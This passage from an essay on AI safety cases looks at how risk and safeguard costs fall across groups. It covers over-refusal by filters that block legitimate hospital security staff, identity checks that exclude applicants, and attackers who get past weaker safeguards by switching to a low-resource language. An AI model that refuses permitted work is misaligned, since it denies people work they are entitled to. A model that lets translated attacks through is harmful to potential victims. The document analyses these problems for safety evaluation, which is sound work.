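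The same study shows why the check should compare the risks that remain rather than how much each group's risk fell. When Levy and colleagues measured only how evenly each option spread its benefits, the options that most reduced inequality appeared the least fair, because they helped people in the dirtiest areas most. Cutting the cyber share would look unfair in the same way, because all the benefit would go to the patients.

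Patients of a badly protected hospital may already face ransomware attacks by people who don't use AI. If a safety case showed this existing risk beside the risk the AI system adds, a reviewer could see whether the system adds risk for people who are already badly exposed. The existing risk should be left out of the comparison with the cap, which applies to added risk.

### Who bears the cost of safeguards

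Part of the extra cost of 11.8 may fall on users whose honest requests the system refuses. Levy and colleagues left costs out of their method but warned that analysts should include them where one part of the population bears more than its share. Health economists do this in distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, which estimates who gains from a programme and who loses because the money spent on it is no longer available for other care.

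The developer can build a second table for legitimate users, with safeguards in the rows and groups of users in the columns. Suppose a new filter refuses 0.1% of all legitimate requests but 20% of those from hospital cybersecurity staff. The overall rate would look excellent even though the filter often blocked people whose work protects patients. Refusals can also affect some biologists more than others. A virologist at a large university may have an office that can arrange vetted access, while one at a small institute in a poorer country has to use the public service and accept its refusals.

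Identity checks can exclude people for reasons unrelated to risk. Suppose 18,000 people apply for vetted access from countries where 1% lack a document the developer accepts, and 2,000 apply from countries where 30% do. The checks exclude 3.9% of applicants overall, but 600 of the 780 people excluded come from the smaller group. The developer could let those 600 qualify another way, such as having a known employer vouch for them. In the cyber example, each vetted account adds 0.0001 expected deaths a year, so admitting all 600 would add 0.06. If the alternative check let through ten times as many attackers, it would add 0.6, almost a third of the share for vetted access. The developer should test the alternative before offering it widely, but 0.06 is small enough that refusing all 600 would be hard to justify.

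Language affects both tables. A classifier may more often miss dangerous requests and refuse harmless ones in languages for which its makers had little training data. The wrongful refusals mostly burden people who speak the language, but the missed requests can endanger anyone, because an attacker can use translation software. In the cyber example, the ten attackers with public accounts add 2 deaths a year. If all ten switched to a language in which weak safeguards made them ten times as likely to succeed, they would add 20 deaths a year.

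An average over ordinary traffic would barely reflect a weakness in one language. If safeguards miss 1% of dangerous requests in most languages and 10% in a language that makes up 1% of the traffic, the overall rate is 1.09%. The developer should test the same dangerous and harmless requests in every language the system supports, have fluent speakers check the translations, and report how often the safeguards miss dangerous requests and block harmless ones in each language. Small tests won't be enough, because even if safeguards stop all of 100 dangerous requests in a language, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence).

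### Adding the result to the safety case

The claims in the invented developer's safety case so far concern pathways and the total. It needs two further claims about people, each with its own support:

- No listed group has an added individual risk above 1 in a million a year.
  - The developer chose the groups before estimating their risk, and an outside reviewer looked for missing ones.
  - The groups' deaths on each pathway add up to the pathway's total, so no deaths have disappeared.
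  - The claim still holds when the developer varies the uncertain inputs within stated ranges.
- The safeguards don't place an unreasonable burden on any listed group of legitimate users.

The example safety cases by Buhl and colleagues and by Clymer and colleagues do not set a limit for any particular group, so they would not expose a problem like the one affecting the patients.

*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) offers a template that can include such claims. An ethics assurance argument is structured like a safety case, but its top claim is that using a system is ethically acceptable. An earlier version, *A Principle-based Ethical Assurance Argument for AI and Autonomous Systems*, builds the template on four principles: justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and respect for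 personal autonomy.

For the invented developer, the estimates on each pathway would support the claim about avoiding harm. Evidence that hospitals use the system to treat patients or block attacks would support the claim about doing good. For the claim about autonomy, the developer would have to explain what it has done for people who never agreed to the risk and for users whom its checks exclude. The table of groups would support the claim about justice, because it shows whether the same people bear the risk and miss the benefit. Unlike a fairness paragraph added at the end of a safety case, this arrangement lets a reviewer reject the justice claim even if the total risk is within the limit.

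According to the University of York, whose researchers wrote the template, the template's standard of acceptability rests on a social contract that gives equal respect and status to everyone affected. That supports checking the patients separately, but it doesn't determine whether their cap should be 1 or 3 in a million. The developer and its regulator still have to choose and defend the number.

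The template is also easier to apply to a system with a known purpose. *Ethics in conversation*, by Kaas, Porter and colleagues, applies it to AI voice agents in healthcare, where the developer can identify the patients and staff who will deal with the system. The victims of frontier AI misuse are harder to identify because most will never have used the model. A frontier developer could ask patients' organisations and hospital staff to review the list of groups and the cap on the victims' behalf, before choosing a division that would be hard to change.

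Publishing the full table could help attackers by showing them which hospitals are badly protected. The developer can publish the type and size of each group, its individual risk and the cap, and show the hospitals' names only to the reviewer. It should also tell these hospitals that they are listed, so they can start repairing their systems.
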